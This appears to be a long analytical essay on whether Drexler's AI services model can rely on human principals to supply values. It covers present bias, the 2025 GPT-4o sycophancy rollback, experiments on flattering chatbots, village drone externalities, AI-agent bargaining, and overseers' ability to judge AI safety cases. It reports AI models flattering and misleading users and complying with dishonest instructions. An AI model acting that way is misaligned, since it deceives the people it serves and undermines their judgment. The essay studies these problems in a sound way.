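Principals can also have short time horizons because their incentives end on a fixed date. Suppose the mayor of the snowplough city faces an election in 18 months, and an AI adviser finds a cheaper road salt that corrodes bridges. It saves $1 million each winter but leads to $15 million of repairs in year eight. The mayor may care about bridges as much as anyone and may have done the sums correctly. Approving the salt is still a sensible way to get re-elected, because the mayor gets credit for the savings and somebody else will get the blame for the bridges. A bonus that depends on this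 quarter's profit gives a manager a similar incentive. A service needn't respect this preference as a value, because the mayor is acting for the city, which will still exist in year eight.

All three can push most principals in the same direction, so adding more principals doesn't cancel the effect, just as having more people didn't help the hospital staff, who all remembered a mild winter.

### Ten now and twelve next year

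Suppose a service gives someone a benefit worth 10 now and costs them 12 next year. They give full weight to the present and multiply everything later by 0.7. Today the service looks worth having:

10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6

Now ask the same person about using the service a year from now, with the cost a year after that. Both amounts are in the future, so both shrink:

0.7 × 10 − 0.7 × 12 = −1.4

They say no. But when next year comes, the 10 is immediate again, and they say yes, though neither the service nor their circumstances have changed.

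Steady discounting doesn't cause this reversal. Someone who multiplies by 0.7 for each year of delay also values today's offer at 1.6. A year in advance, they value the same offer at 0.7 × 10 − 0.49 × 12, or 1.12, which is smaller but still positive. A service that observes only what people accept today therefore can't distinguish the woman who wants to see Patagonia from the man who is awake at two. To do so, it would have to ask them about a choice whose consequences were all still in the future.

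It is harder to say which judgment the service should take as its principal's. The year-ahead judgment weighs the benefit and the cost evenly, and the person almost always holds it, except when the 10 is on offer. If they accept every year for ten years, they gain 100 and lose 120. But today's judgment is the instruction they gave, and plans made far in advance can be mistaken too. Someone who decided in January to study every evening may be right to go to a friend's party in June. A service that overruled them would be acting on its own theory of what was good for them, and AI services weren't supposed to need such a theory.

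A reasonable compromise is for the service to show people both sums and ask whether they want to be held to the year-ahead judgment. If they say yes, that is also an instruction, and the service can follow it without any theory of what is good for them. Otherwise, it should do what they ask today.

This works only if the service hasn't distorted the reflection it relies on. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated and acted on them, and most of these users said they still believed the theories rather than expressing regret. Such cases were very rare, but a service that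 waited for people to disown their choices would learn about the regretted messages and miss most of the conspiracy theory cases.

### Services that please the people they harm

In section 14.7 of the 2019 report, Drexler calls services "seductive" if they harm people who welcome them. His examples, already familiar then, were addictive games, comfortable filter bubbles, and messages tuned for appeal regardless of truth. In section 26.7, while arguing that human oversight makes designs better, he concedes that "effective human oversight is not enough to avoid enormous problems", because a system can give people what they think they want and still leave them worse off. He compares this to news that goes viral whether or not it is true, and to food that stimulates the appetite whether or not it is healthy. Bad actors might build such systems deliberately, but he thinks competition for customers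 could also produce them.

This weakens premise 3 more than it weakens anything Drexler himself claims. A video feed can be a properly bounded service because the viewer chooses it, can correct it by tapping a button, and can stop it by closing it. Premises 1 and 2 may both hold even when he stays up watching until two in the morning.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

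OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. During this part of training, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain.

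User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small number of users tried it first and seemed to like it. The automated tests looked good too, though none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

Drexler counts on users' corrections to improve services, but here the corrections themselves reflected users' short-term preferences. People typically rate an answer soon after reading it. If ChatGPT encourages someone to quit their job, they may give it a thumbs-up that evening and run out of money three months later, and hardly anyone goes back to change the rating. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ratings of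 Claude show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than usual.

To its credit, OpenAI reversed the update within days, and it monitored user feedback, among other things, when deciding to do so. People can evidently object to excessive flattery. A milder version might have lasted much longer, and according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

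### What flattering models do to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments with imagined conflicts. Across the three experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality, and in the live conversations they were 13% more willing to return to the flattering model.

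People may not recognise flattery. Study participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". In the *Invisible Saboteurs* experiment (2025), sycophantic chatbots misled novices on problem-solving tasks, yet most participants couldn't tell the sycophantic chatbot from the other one and rated both highly. We can't expect principals to correct flattery if they mistake it for good service.

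Other experiments found less harm. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the same model. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy first ended up right on 81.9% of test questions, the ordinary version on 59.6% and the most flattering one on 8.7%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated their satisfaction with the accurate version 3.76 out of 5 and with the ordinary one 4.41. Yet people changed their opinions about equally often with every version, and in another study of 198 people the version made no detectable difference to the quality of the emails they wrote. The accurate version may also have been colder, which could partly explain its lower ratings.

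The main contrary result comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which gave 1,510 people a selection of 30 economic decisions, such as how much to invest or give away. Participants first said which way they leaned, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the person's leaning than one against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made their answers more accurate where there was a right answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive participants apart. A chatbot instructed to flatter more had no significant effect either way.

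These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose study had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. Flattery may leave people worse off than criticism would, while an ordinary chatbot is still better than no advice for many decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann also accept that flattery could do more harm when someone's identity or ego is at stake, as it usually is in a quarrel.

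Their result is less reassuring about short horizons. Two of the 30 decisions involved patience, such as whether to take $2 now or leave some of it for a week at 2% interest. If a chatbot talks savers into spending a little more and spenders into saving a little more, the two groups move closer together without people becoming more far-sighted on average.

Neither study found that people want ever more flattery. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's found extra flattery slightly less useful. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models, which all favoured the user's side but had not become significantly more sycophantic since 2024. So competition may keep flattery at a level people enjoy instead of steadily increasing it.

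People's approval of an AI can change over time, which a single conversation can't show. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it either seek a personal relationship with the user or avoid one. At first people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Meanwhile, people had grown more attached to these versions and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, with no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health.

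The trial tested relationship-seeking, which is different from flattery, and its finding of no benefit doesn't establish harm. Still, it shows that the same people can judge the same service differently over time. A company that trained its model on users' first impressions would overestimate how much they would like it a month later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a worse outcome, with sustained companionship predicting lower well-being over about a year, but only 439 of its original 1,182 participants returned for the second survey, and they weren't randomly assigned to their habits.

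### Whether short-sighted people would choose the remedies

One reply is that people can commission better advice. An adviser could set out the long-term drawbacks of each option, and Drexler wants design services to report risks and perverse consequences to regulators as well as users. This would help people who are short-sighted because they don't know what is coming, and many of them would choose it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people were keener to consult a chatbot on decisions where they later found it useful. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people also came to like the relationship-avoiding versions more as the weeks passed, so they may come to like a blunt adviser if they use it for long enough.

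But the person in the example already knows about the 12, so even a clear report on next year's costs leaves today's sum at 1.6. The mayor also knows about the bridges, and has a good reason not to commission a report that an opponent could quote. In the mayor's case, the useful part of Drexler's suggestion is that the regulator gets the report whether or not the mayor wants it.

People can also bind themselves in advance. A year ahead, the person in the example would pay up to 1.4 to make the service unavailable. Once the 10 was on offer, they would pay up to 1.6 to undo the restriction. The restriction therefore has to hold even when the principal's latest instruction is to lift it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that services should accept correction from the people they serve.

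A short delay avoids most of this conflict. If the service starts only the day after someone asks for it, the 10 is also in the future when they decide, so the sum is already −1.4. Real present bias probably fades more gradually, so a day may not be enough. The service makes people wait but never refuses a request. Someone who knew their own weakness might well choose this when calm. Someone who expected to behave sensibly next time would see no need for it, and anyone could switch to a competitor that didn't make them wait. The mayor wouldn't choose the delay, though mayors may be willing to bind their successors.

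Legal protection is more promising for present bias, partly because legislation is slow. Voters considering a rule that takes effect next year judge future temptations in advance, when they are most likely to see what they would lose by giving in. A man who watches videos until two in the morning might vote for a law against feeds that play the next video automatically. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require models to be tested for sycophancy before release, because they doubt the market will solve the problem.

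Such laws also restrict people who have made no mistake. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users complained that constant validation made its feedback meaningless, but others valued the validation as emotional support in difficult times. Requiring warnings or a way to turn flattery off would restrict this second group less than a ban would.

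Law is least effective against the short-term incentives that terms of office create, because legislators serve terms too. For example, a rule that makes cities set aside money for bridge repairs costs money before the next election but brings most of its benefit afterward. Legislators sometimes pass such rules anyway, especially after a bridge collapses.

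## Conflicting interests and people without a say

People who look decades ahead can still harm each other, and services that do exactly what each person asks can make the harm worse. Suppose each of the 100 households in a village can commission a drone service to deliver its shopping. The service raises that household's welfare by 5 units a year, but the noise of each drone lowers every household's welfare by 0.1 units, including that of the household that ordered it.

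Commissioning a drone adds 4.9 to a household's own total, whatever the others do. But if all 100 households commission one, each gains 5 and loses 10 (100 × 0.1), which leaves it at −5. Everyone would be better off with no drones, yet a household that gave up its drone while the others kept theirs would fall from −5 to −9.9.

More generally, if a service is worth *b* to its owner and causes each of *n* people a loss of *c*, the owner gains whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but the group gains only when *b* is greater than *nc*. In a village of 20 households, each would gain 3. With 50 they would break even, and with 100 they would all lose. Adding principals makes things worse here because each new one adds noise for all the others.

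Nobody in the village is short-sighted or badly informed. The hospital could have avoided its unwanted combination of services by asking the board about it, but the villagers could know all these totals and still order drones. A rule that covered everyone would help. Each drone does 9.9 in total harm to the other 99 households, so a charge of that size would stop every household from using one. If somebody held a vote to ban drones, it would pass unanimously.

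### Serving the operator and serving society

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The drones are directly aligned with every household in the village, but they are not socially aligned.

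In one of their examples, Ted builds a system to screen job applications and leaves out race to avoid bias. The system picks up race from names, addresses and schools, and repeats the bias in its training data. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted didn't want it. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. He finds out that it is sharply increasing political polarisation and doesn't change it. The system does what he asked, so it fails only by the social standard.

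Ted needs better engineering and would presumably welcome it. Most of the safeguards Drexler proposes, such as clarifying questions and warnings about side effects, are for people like Ted. They do much less about Mark, who already knows what his system does.

For cases like Mark's, Korinek and Balwit look to governance through social norms, laws, markets and the technical design of systems. Their ideal is a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's welfare into one score. They consider this unattainable in practice and settle for a partial ordering, in which society can rank some outcomes but not others. In the village, any sensible formula ranks having no drones above having 100, because every household prefers having none. It is harder to rank a plan that gives 90 households quiet and sends all the noise over the other ten. This limited social alignment requires much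 less than value loading, but somebody still has to impose it on people who would rather have the drone.

Drexler recognises that a service to one person may threaten another's job, privacy, business or country's security. He adds that both sides may have "conflicting yet legitimate interests", so the remedies raise political, legal and economic questions that better-designed services won't settle.

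### Organisations that want resources and power

Drexler expects the organisations that employ AI services to pursue resources and power, even if the services have no reason to. A company that sells translations benefits from a larger market share, though its translation service does not. The company can use one service to find rivals worth buying, another to draft amendments to a copyright bill, and a third to identify understaffed regulators. When these tasks are finished, it can commission more.

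Drexler observes that the global economy as a whole already pursues Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals. He calls these tendencies tropisms, biologists' word for the way a plant grows towards light, and warns against treating them as the will of a single agent. His recent essay *The Resource Frame* lists profit maximisation by companies or AI systems among the worse ways goal-seeking behaviour could arise.

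Under Premise 3, principals supply the values that services lack. When the principal is a company, one of those values is its own growth. Companies have always wanted to grow, but competitors, courts and their own employees have held them back. AI services take over some of those employees' work, and the AI models that Köbis and colleagues tested were more willing than people to follow dishonest instructions.

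### Unequal weight

Even principals who harm nobody don't have equal influence. Suppose ten households in a town each spend $9,000 a year on AI services, and the other 90 spend $100 each. The ten account for 91% of the spending, so developers have good reason to build what those ten want and to answer their complaints first. If another 90 households start spending $100 each, the original ten still account for 83%.

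Spending is a poor measure of how much something matters to people. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to their welfare. Suppose a quiet street would do each of two people as much good as a 1% increase in wealth. The one with $20,000 would pay about $200 for it, and the one with $2 million about $20,000. In a market, the second person's wish therefore counts a hundred times as much as the first person's, although the quiet street matters equally to both.

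To use AI services, people also need an internet connection, a language the model handles well, and a developer willing to serve them. The trend towards very large models may leave only a few companies able to compete, and *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists the resulting economic concentration among the questions that Drexler says little about. Elections correct for some of this because a vote counts the same whatever the voter earns, but nobody votes on most of the tasks that companies commission.

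### Those who commission nothing

Some people affected by AI services have no say in them, and their interests count only if somebody else speaks up. A farmer who has never used an AI service may live under the drones' route, or a model may sort her loan application. She can complain, sue or vote if she finds out and the company operates somewhere her vote or a lawsuit can affect it. A regulator, a union or a citizens' group can also act for her.

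People born in 2090 can't do any of this, although they may have to live with the dry aquifer. Someone alive today has to guess what they will want. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who examines whether public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can make recommendations but can't veto a decision, so people alive today still make the final choice.

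Animals at least exist now, and a service could learn a lot about what hurts hens by watching them. But Drexler's approval models predict what people would approve of. If most people approve of cheap eggs, an accurate model will predict that approval regardless of how the hens react, and consulting more people who buy cheap eggs won't change the prediction.

Many people do care about hens, but they face the drone problem in reverse. Suppose a service that inspects farms costs 5 to commission, and each of 100 people would value the result at 0.1. Together they value it at 10, but anyone who pays for it alone loses 4.9, so perhaps nobody does. The inspection is a moral public good, which is something many people want for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, the free-rider problem, in which each person leaves the cost to others,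 is surprisingly hard to escape. Even people willing to speak for animals may therefore do less for them than they collectively want.

AI systems may also belong on this list. Drexler accepts that some of them, including emulations of human beings, could be persons in the moral sense, and that failing to treat them as such risks inadvertently doing grave harm. He hopes to avoid much of this problem, because a system can solve difficult problems without being equivalent to a mind. Where computational persons exist, he thinks they could live alongside humans under effective laws that restrict everyone as little as possible. He adds that humans may need advanced AI even to understand what would count as harming a mind so unlike their own.

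An AI system may not be able to speak reliably for itself, because its developer earns money from its work and may have trained it in how to talk about itself. If every system had a vote, anyone with enough computing power could multiply their influence by running more copies.

### Bargaining through AI representatives

AI might also help people settle their conflicts directly. Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. It seldom is, because the parties have to find each other, negotiate, and enforce what they agree. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, proposes that everyone have an AI agent that knows their preferences in detail and does all this in a fraction of a second.

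If your child has asthma, your agent announces a higher price for diesel trucks to use your street. A delivery truck's agent then works out whether to pay you and your neighbours or take another route. If a woman in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price and clear the way. The idea also has public funding. Obadia (2026) sets out a research programme for ARIA, a British government funder, in which AI agents faithfully represent people and negotiate cheaply for them.

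This could work very well in the village. Suppose every household has a right to quiet. A household that wants a drone must then pay each of the other 99 at least 0.1, or 9.9 in total. The drone is worth only 4.9 to it, so it doesn't order one, and the village ends at 0 instead of −5. Unlike a ban, bargaining also allows drones whose benefit exceeds the harm to the neighbours. If a sick man values having his medicine delivered by drone at 20, he can compensate every neighbour and still come out about 10 ahead.

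But a neighbour who knows how much he needs the drone could refuse to accept less than 9. Krier proposes a bargaining club to prevent this. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and every member receives the same payment if the deal goes through. Krier argues that members then gain nothing by exaggerating and may cause the deal to fail.

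That depends on what sets the price. Suppose the highest entry sets it, and everyone's true minimum is 0.1. If one neighbour enters 0.15, all 99 receive 0.15. The sick man still wants the drone at a total of 14.85, so he pays, and the neighbour gains by exaggerating. The club could remove the temptation by fixing the price before anyone answers, but then a neighbour who honestly needs more could block the drone, unless the others can overrule her. Krier also suggests a regular tax on the prices people claim, which discourages bluffing but also charges people who truly can't bear noise for saying so.

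The result also depends on who starts with which right. If households have a right to fly drones, the neighbours must pay to stop them. Grounding one drone is worth 9.9 to the other 99 households together, and its owner would accept a little over 4.9 to ground it. Both sides would gain from a deal, but each neighbour would rather let the others pay for it. Krier accepts that agents can't decide who should start with which right, and leaves this to existing law and democratic politics. He also accepts that a poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs the cash. For some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would have agents negotiate with equal votes instead of money.

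Bargaining would add a new kind of inequality if people with better AI models got better terms. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter, predicts that outcomes will depend partly on how capable a person's agent is, though this prediction rests on economic theory, not experiments. In the medicine example, the man and his neighbours have a surplus of 10 to divide. If a stronger model on one side moved the split from 5–5 to 6–4, the loss to the other side would be small in one deal, but people with weaker models would keep getting the smaller share over thousands of deals a year.

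Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than yours, and that governments could give poor people vouchers for a basic agent, much as they provide public defenders. The comparison with phones is doubtful, because a rich person can pay for a larger model or let it work on each deal for longer. Vouchers are a better answer because they would bring many non-users into the bargaining, but someone with a basic agent could still face a much better one.

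Governments are also hard to bargain with. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody can enforce a contract against them. Krier thinks that public records and automated audits would help deter abuse. He expects the state, rather than bargaining, to prevent some dangers, such as a terrorist with a pathogen.

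Future people cannot make offers or collect payments. A government could appoint an agent for them and give it a budget, but whoever set the budget would be deciding how much future people's interests count.

### Drexler's argument from abundance

Drexler's own reply to conflicting interests is that people bargaining over resources have less reason to fight over their shares if AI makes the total enormously larger. In a 2018 London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he asked what would happen if resources grew a thousandfold. He uses "Paretotopian" to describe futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. A 2024 essay with the same title sets out the reasoning with two parties and logarithmic utility.

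Suppose each party has half of everything today. The table gives the change in a party's utility from today, using natural logarithms, for different amounts of growth and different shares of the new total.

| Growth of the total | With 50% | With 90% | With 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

Raising a share from 50% to 90% adds 0.59 in every row, so growth doesn't reduce the reward for greed, but it does make greed a worse gamble. Suppose a party that tries to take 90% and fails ends up where it is today. With growth of 1.5 times, the attempt beats an equal split as long as the chance of failure is below 59%. With thousandfold growth, the chance of failure has to be below 8%, and lower still if failure means a war that leaves the party worse off than today. A party left with 10% after thousandfold growth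 is also much less desperate, since it is still far ahead of where it started.

Drexler says this holds only if the parties expect the growth and understand what it implies before they choose, and only if they in effect make a single decision about all of it. Ten doublings also multiply the total by about a thousand, but a party that looks only one doubling ahead compares 0.69 from an equal split with 1.28 from a 90% share, so it would gamble on any chance of failure below 46%. At the growth rate of about 3.5% a year that Drexler gives as typical, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years, so no government has yet faced the decision he describes. In 2018 he also said that such growth was outside serious policy discussion, and he wanted analysts to prepare plans for when that changed.

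Status is harder to share than wealth, because only a tenth of people can be in the richest tenth. If people cared only about how their wealth compared with the average, thousandfold growth would add nothing, and only the 0.59 would be left to compete for. Most people presumably care about both. Drexler suggests that billionaires could stay on top and build starships while the world's poorest had only orbital spacecraft. This arrangement would satisfy many people who now lack clean water, but he concedes that the wish for power over others remains a problem.

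Security is a more serious difficulty. The party with 10% ends at 5.30 only if the party with 90% lets it keep what it has. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* accepts that abundance deals with the motive for conflict but not with security. Drexler answers that a rich neighbour isn't dangerous if everyone can build effective defences and verify that others aren't preparing to attack. The 2024 essay asserts that such stability is possible however unequally resources are divided, but leaves the detailed case for other work. If he is wrong, a 90% share is worth much more than 0.59, because it provides safety as well as goods, and both parties have a strong reason to want it.

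Some things can't be divided. The village can be quiet or full of drones, and a thousandfold increase in wealth would probably put more drones in the air. Richer people could offer more to get their way, but their opponents would also want more to give in. With logarithmic utility, someone with $100,000 needs about $10,500 to make up for a loss of 0.1 units of utility, and someone with $100 million needs about $10.5 million. Making both sides a thousand times richer therefore makes it no easier for either to buy the other off. People who believe embryo research is wrong usually aren't asking for compensation.

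If total resources grew a thousandfold, one per cent of them would be ten times everything people have today, so even slight generosity towards animals or future people, who have no say, might still help them greatly. But Drexler's main reason for the powerful to share is that greed risks conflict, so he advises them to aim for an outcome that looks reasonably fair to the other parties. That reason doesn't cover animals or future people, because they can't start a conflict over their share.

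## Consequences and values that principals cannot foresee

Animals and future people depend on the goodwill of those who commission AI services, but someone can mean well without knowing what a service will do. People often don't know this even when they are deciding only for themselves.

Suppose a company sells a bereavement service, an AI system trained on a dead relative's messages and voice recordings to talk like them. Ruth, whose husband died in the spring, is considering it. Nobody knows what ten years of such conversations would do to people. The company's AI has written a 300-page case that the service is safe, but neither Ruth nor the health regulator can tell whether the reasoning is sound. Even if Ruth knew every effect, she might not know whether talking to the imitation every morning is a good way to spend her widowhood, or whether switching it off would wrong anybody.

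Better forecasts would help Ruth predict the effects, and better ways of checking would help her assess the safety case, but neither would settle what she ought to want. A thousand other customers would have much the same three problems, so consulting them too would do little to support premise 3.

### Effects that appear too late

In section 23.5 of the 2019 report, Drexler concedes that approval models "may fail to reflect unpredictable, unintended consequences". If no service predicts that widows who use the imitation will stop seeing their friends, an approval model cannot take that consequence into account.

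An AGI agent with fully loaded values would have the same trouble foreseeing consequences, because knowing what people care about isn't enough to predict how a new product will affect them. The agent might be very good at forecasting, but a forecasting service might be too. Unforeseen effects are therefore a reason to object to AI services in particular only if services make harm harder to notice or undo than a single system would.

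Drexler accepts that rapid improvement in AI will increase the scope for bad choices, but he expects developers to be reasonably cautious and to learn from experience. Whether they learn in time is an old question about technology, and its best-known form is the dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, changing it has become expensive and slow.

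*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now everyone knows about the pollution, but change is hard because so many other technologies depend on the car.

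An AI service can get from the easy stage to the hard one within a year. Suppose the bereavement service begins to isolate people in January, when it has 10,000 users, and the number of users doubles every two months. If nobody notices for eight months, the company starts to correct the problem when the service has 160,000 users, about 94% of whom signed up after the harm began. If a redesign takes another two months and sales continue, the service will have 320,000 users by the time the redesign is finished.

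If use doubles every *d* months and people take *L* months to notice a harm, use grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) before they begin to correct it. Halving the delay from eight months to four cuts the factor from 16 to 4. Slowing growth to one doubling every four months has the same effect, so a regulator that can't detect loneliness any sooner could instead limit how fast the company adds customers. Eight months isn't a pessimistic guess for a harm as gradual as isolation, given that Anthropic took 72 days to find a false police tip in its own records. Some harms show up within days, though, and no service keeps doubling forever.

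Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he recommended keeping several technical options open, and that many small units leave people freer to change course than a few very large ones. AI services partly fit this advice, because a bounded task gives the principal a natural moment to stop. But if most services run on a few general models, those models are the very large units that Collingridge wanted to avoid.

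Croy objects that the remedy requires some of the foresight that Collingridge thought we lacked. Being ready to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can spend everything on it, so a developer has to estimate how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring car exhaust, because they had neither the foresight nor the means to monitor it. Croy advises only that some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct. He also points out that most technologies are partly understood. By 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone could have forecast those of cars in 1908.

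The bereavement service is also somewhere in between, since people already know something about grief and about AI companions. But it belongs to a class of technology whose risks are hard to manage. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which examines how Collingridge's dilemma has worked out in practice, finds that societies have managed risks better when they understood what caused the harm. They have struggled when the risk depended heavily on how people responded to an innovation, and when a technology's capabilities were diffuse and poorly defined. Both are true of general AI models.

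### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasting AI's capabilities should be easier than forecasting its effects on widows, because researchers measure capability with published tests and thousands of well-informed people follow the results. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
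|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
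| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take years |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly, as what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

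Forecasters are sometimes accurate, however. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were fairly close on several other tests, though they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Todd also notes that most people correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or national income by now.

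The remaining errors are big enough to matter to a regulator. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close to that more than three years early. A regulator who timed new rules by that forecast would have been late by about a parliamentary term. The employment forecast was right, but it was too coarse to help anyone predict which new product would isolate which group of people.

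AI can now help principals with forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in predicting a wide variety of events. In another contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI entrants by only 0.26 points per question, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. That gap is too small to show that the professionals were better. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. A team of all 274 AI entrants did much worse than the team of the ten best.

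But these contests cover a fairly short period. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as reliable as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, but Ruth needs to know what will happen over ten years. Somebody also has to write the questions. A forecaster might give an excellent answer to "Will users of this service see their friends less often by next June?", but only if someone had already thought to ask about friends.

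### Judging what one could not have produced

Suppose the company's AI did consider the service's effect on friendships, and page 212 of its safety case explains why the service won't isolate anyone. The regulator would no longer have to foresee the effect, but would have to decide whether the explanation is right.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini on questions that involved expert knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents and detecting deception. The majority answer among the people who saw a question was right 49.9% of the time, and GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time. The gap is probably wider now, because GPT-5-mini is a small model and well behind the best models of late 2026.

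People who are less accurate than a model on average can still help by catching its mistakes, but people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Even a perfect rule for when to trust the people would have raised accuracy only to about 78%. A rule based on how confident the model and the people were reached 69.3%, hardly better than the model alone, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

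Xu and colleagues then gave people help on the questions where the model was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. People gained 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model's suggestions were correct but only 5.3 points where they were wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Breaking a question into parts helped with some kinds of question, but not with detecting deception. A regulator with this sort of help would approve more of the good safety cases without catching many more of the bad ones.

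Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, is a more promising kind of help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false claim about unfamiliar science, such as research on mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). The share who chose the true claim rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. A single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, true or false, didn't help. Combining several people's judgments after a debate, weighting some more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

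This supports Drexler's advice to have AI systems compete to find problems in each other's plans. But even with the best method, people were wrong about a third of the time, compared with half the time if they had guessed at random. Other results are also mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people with extra assistance did no better overall than people who only consulted an accurate model.

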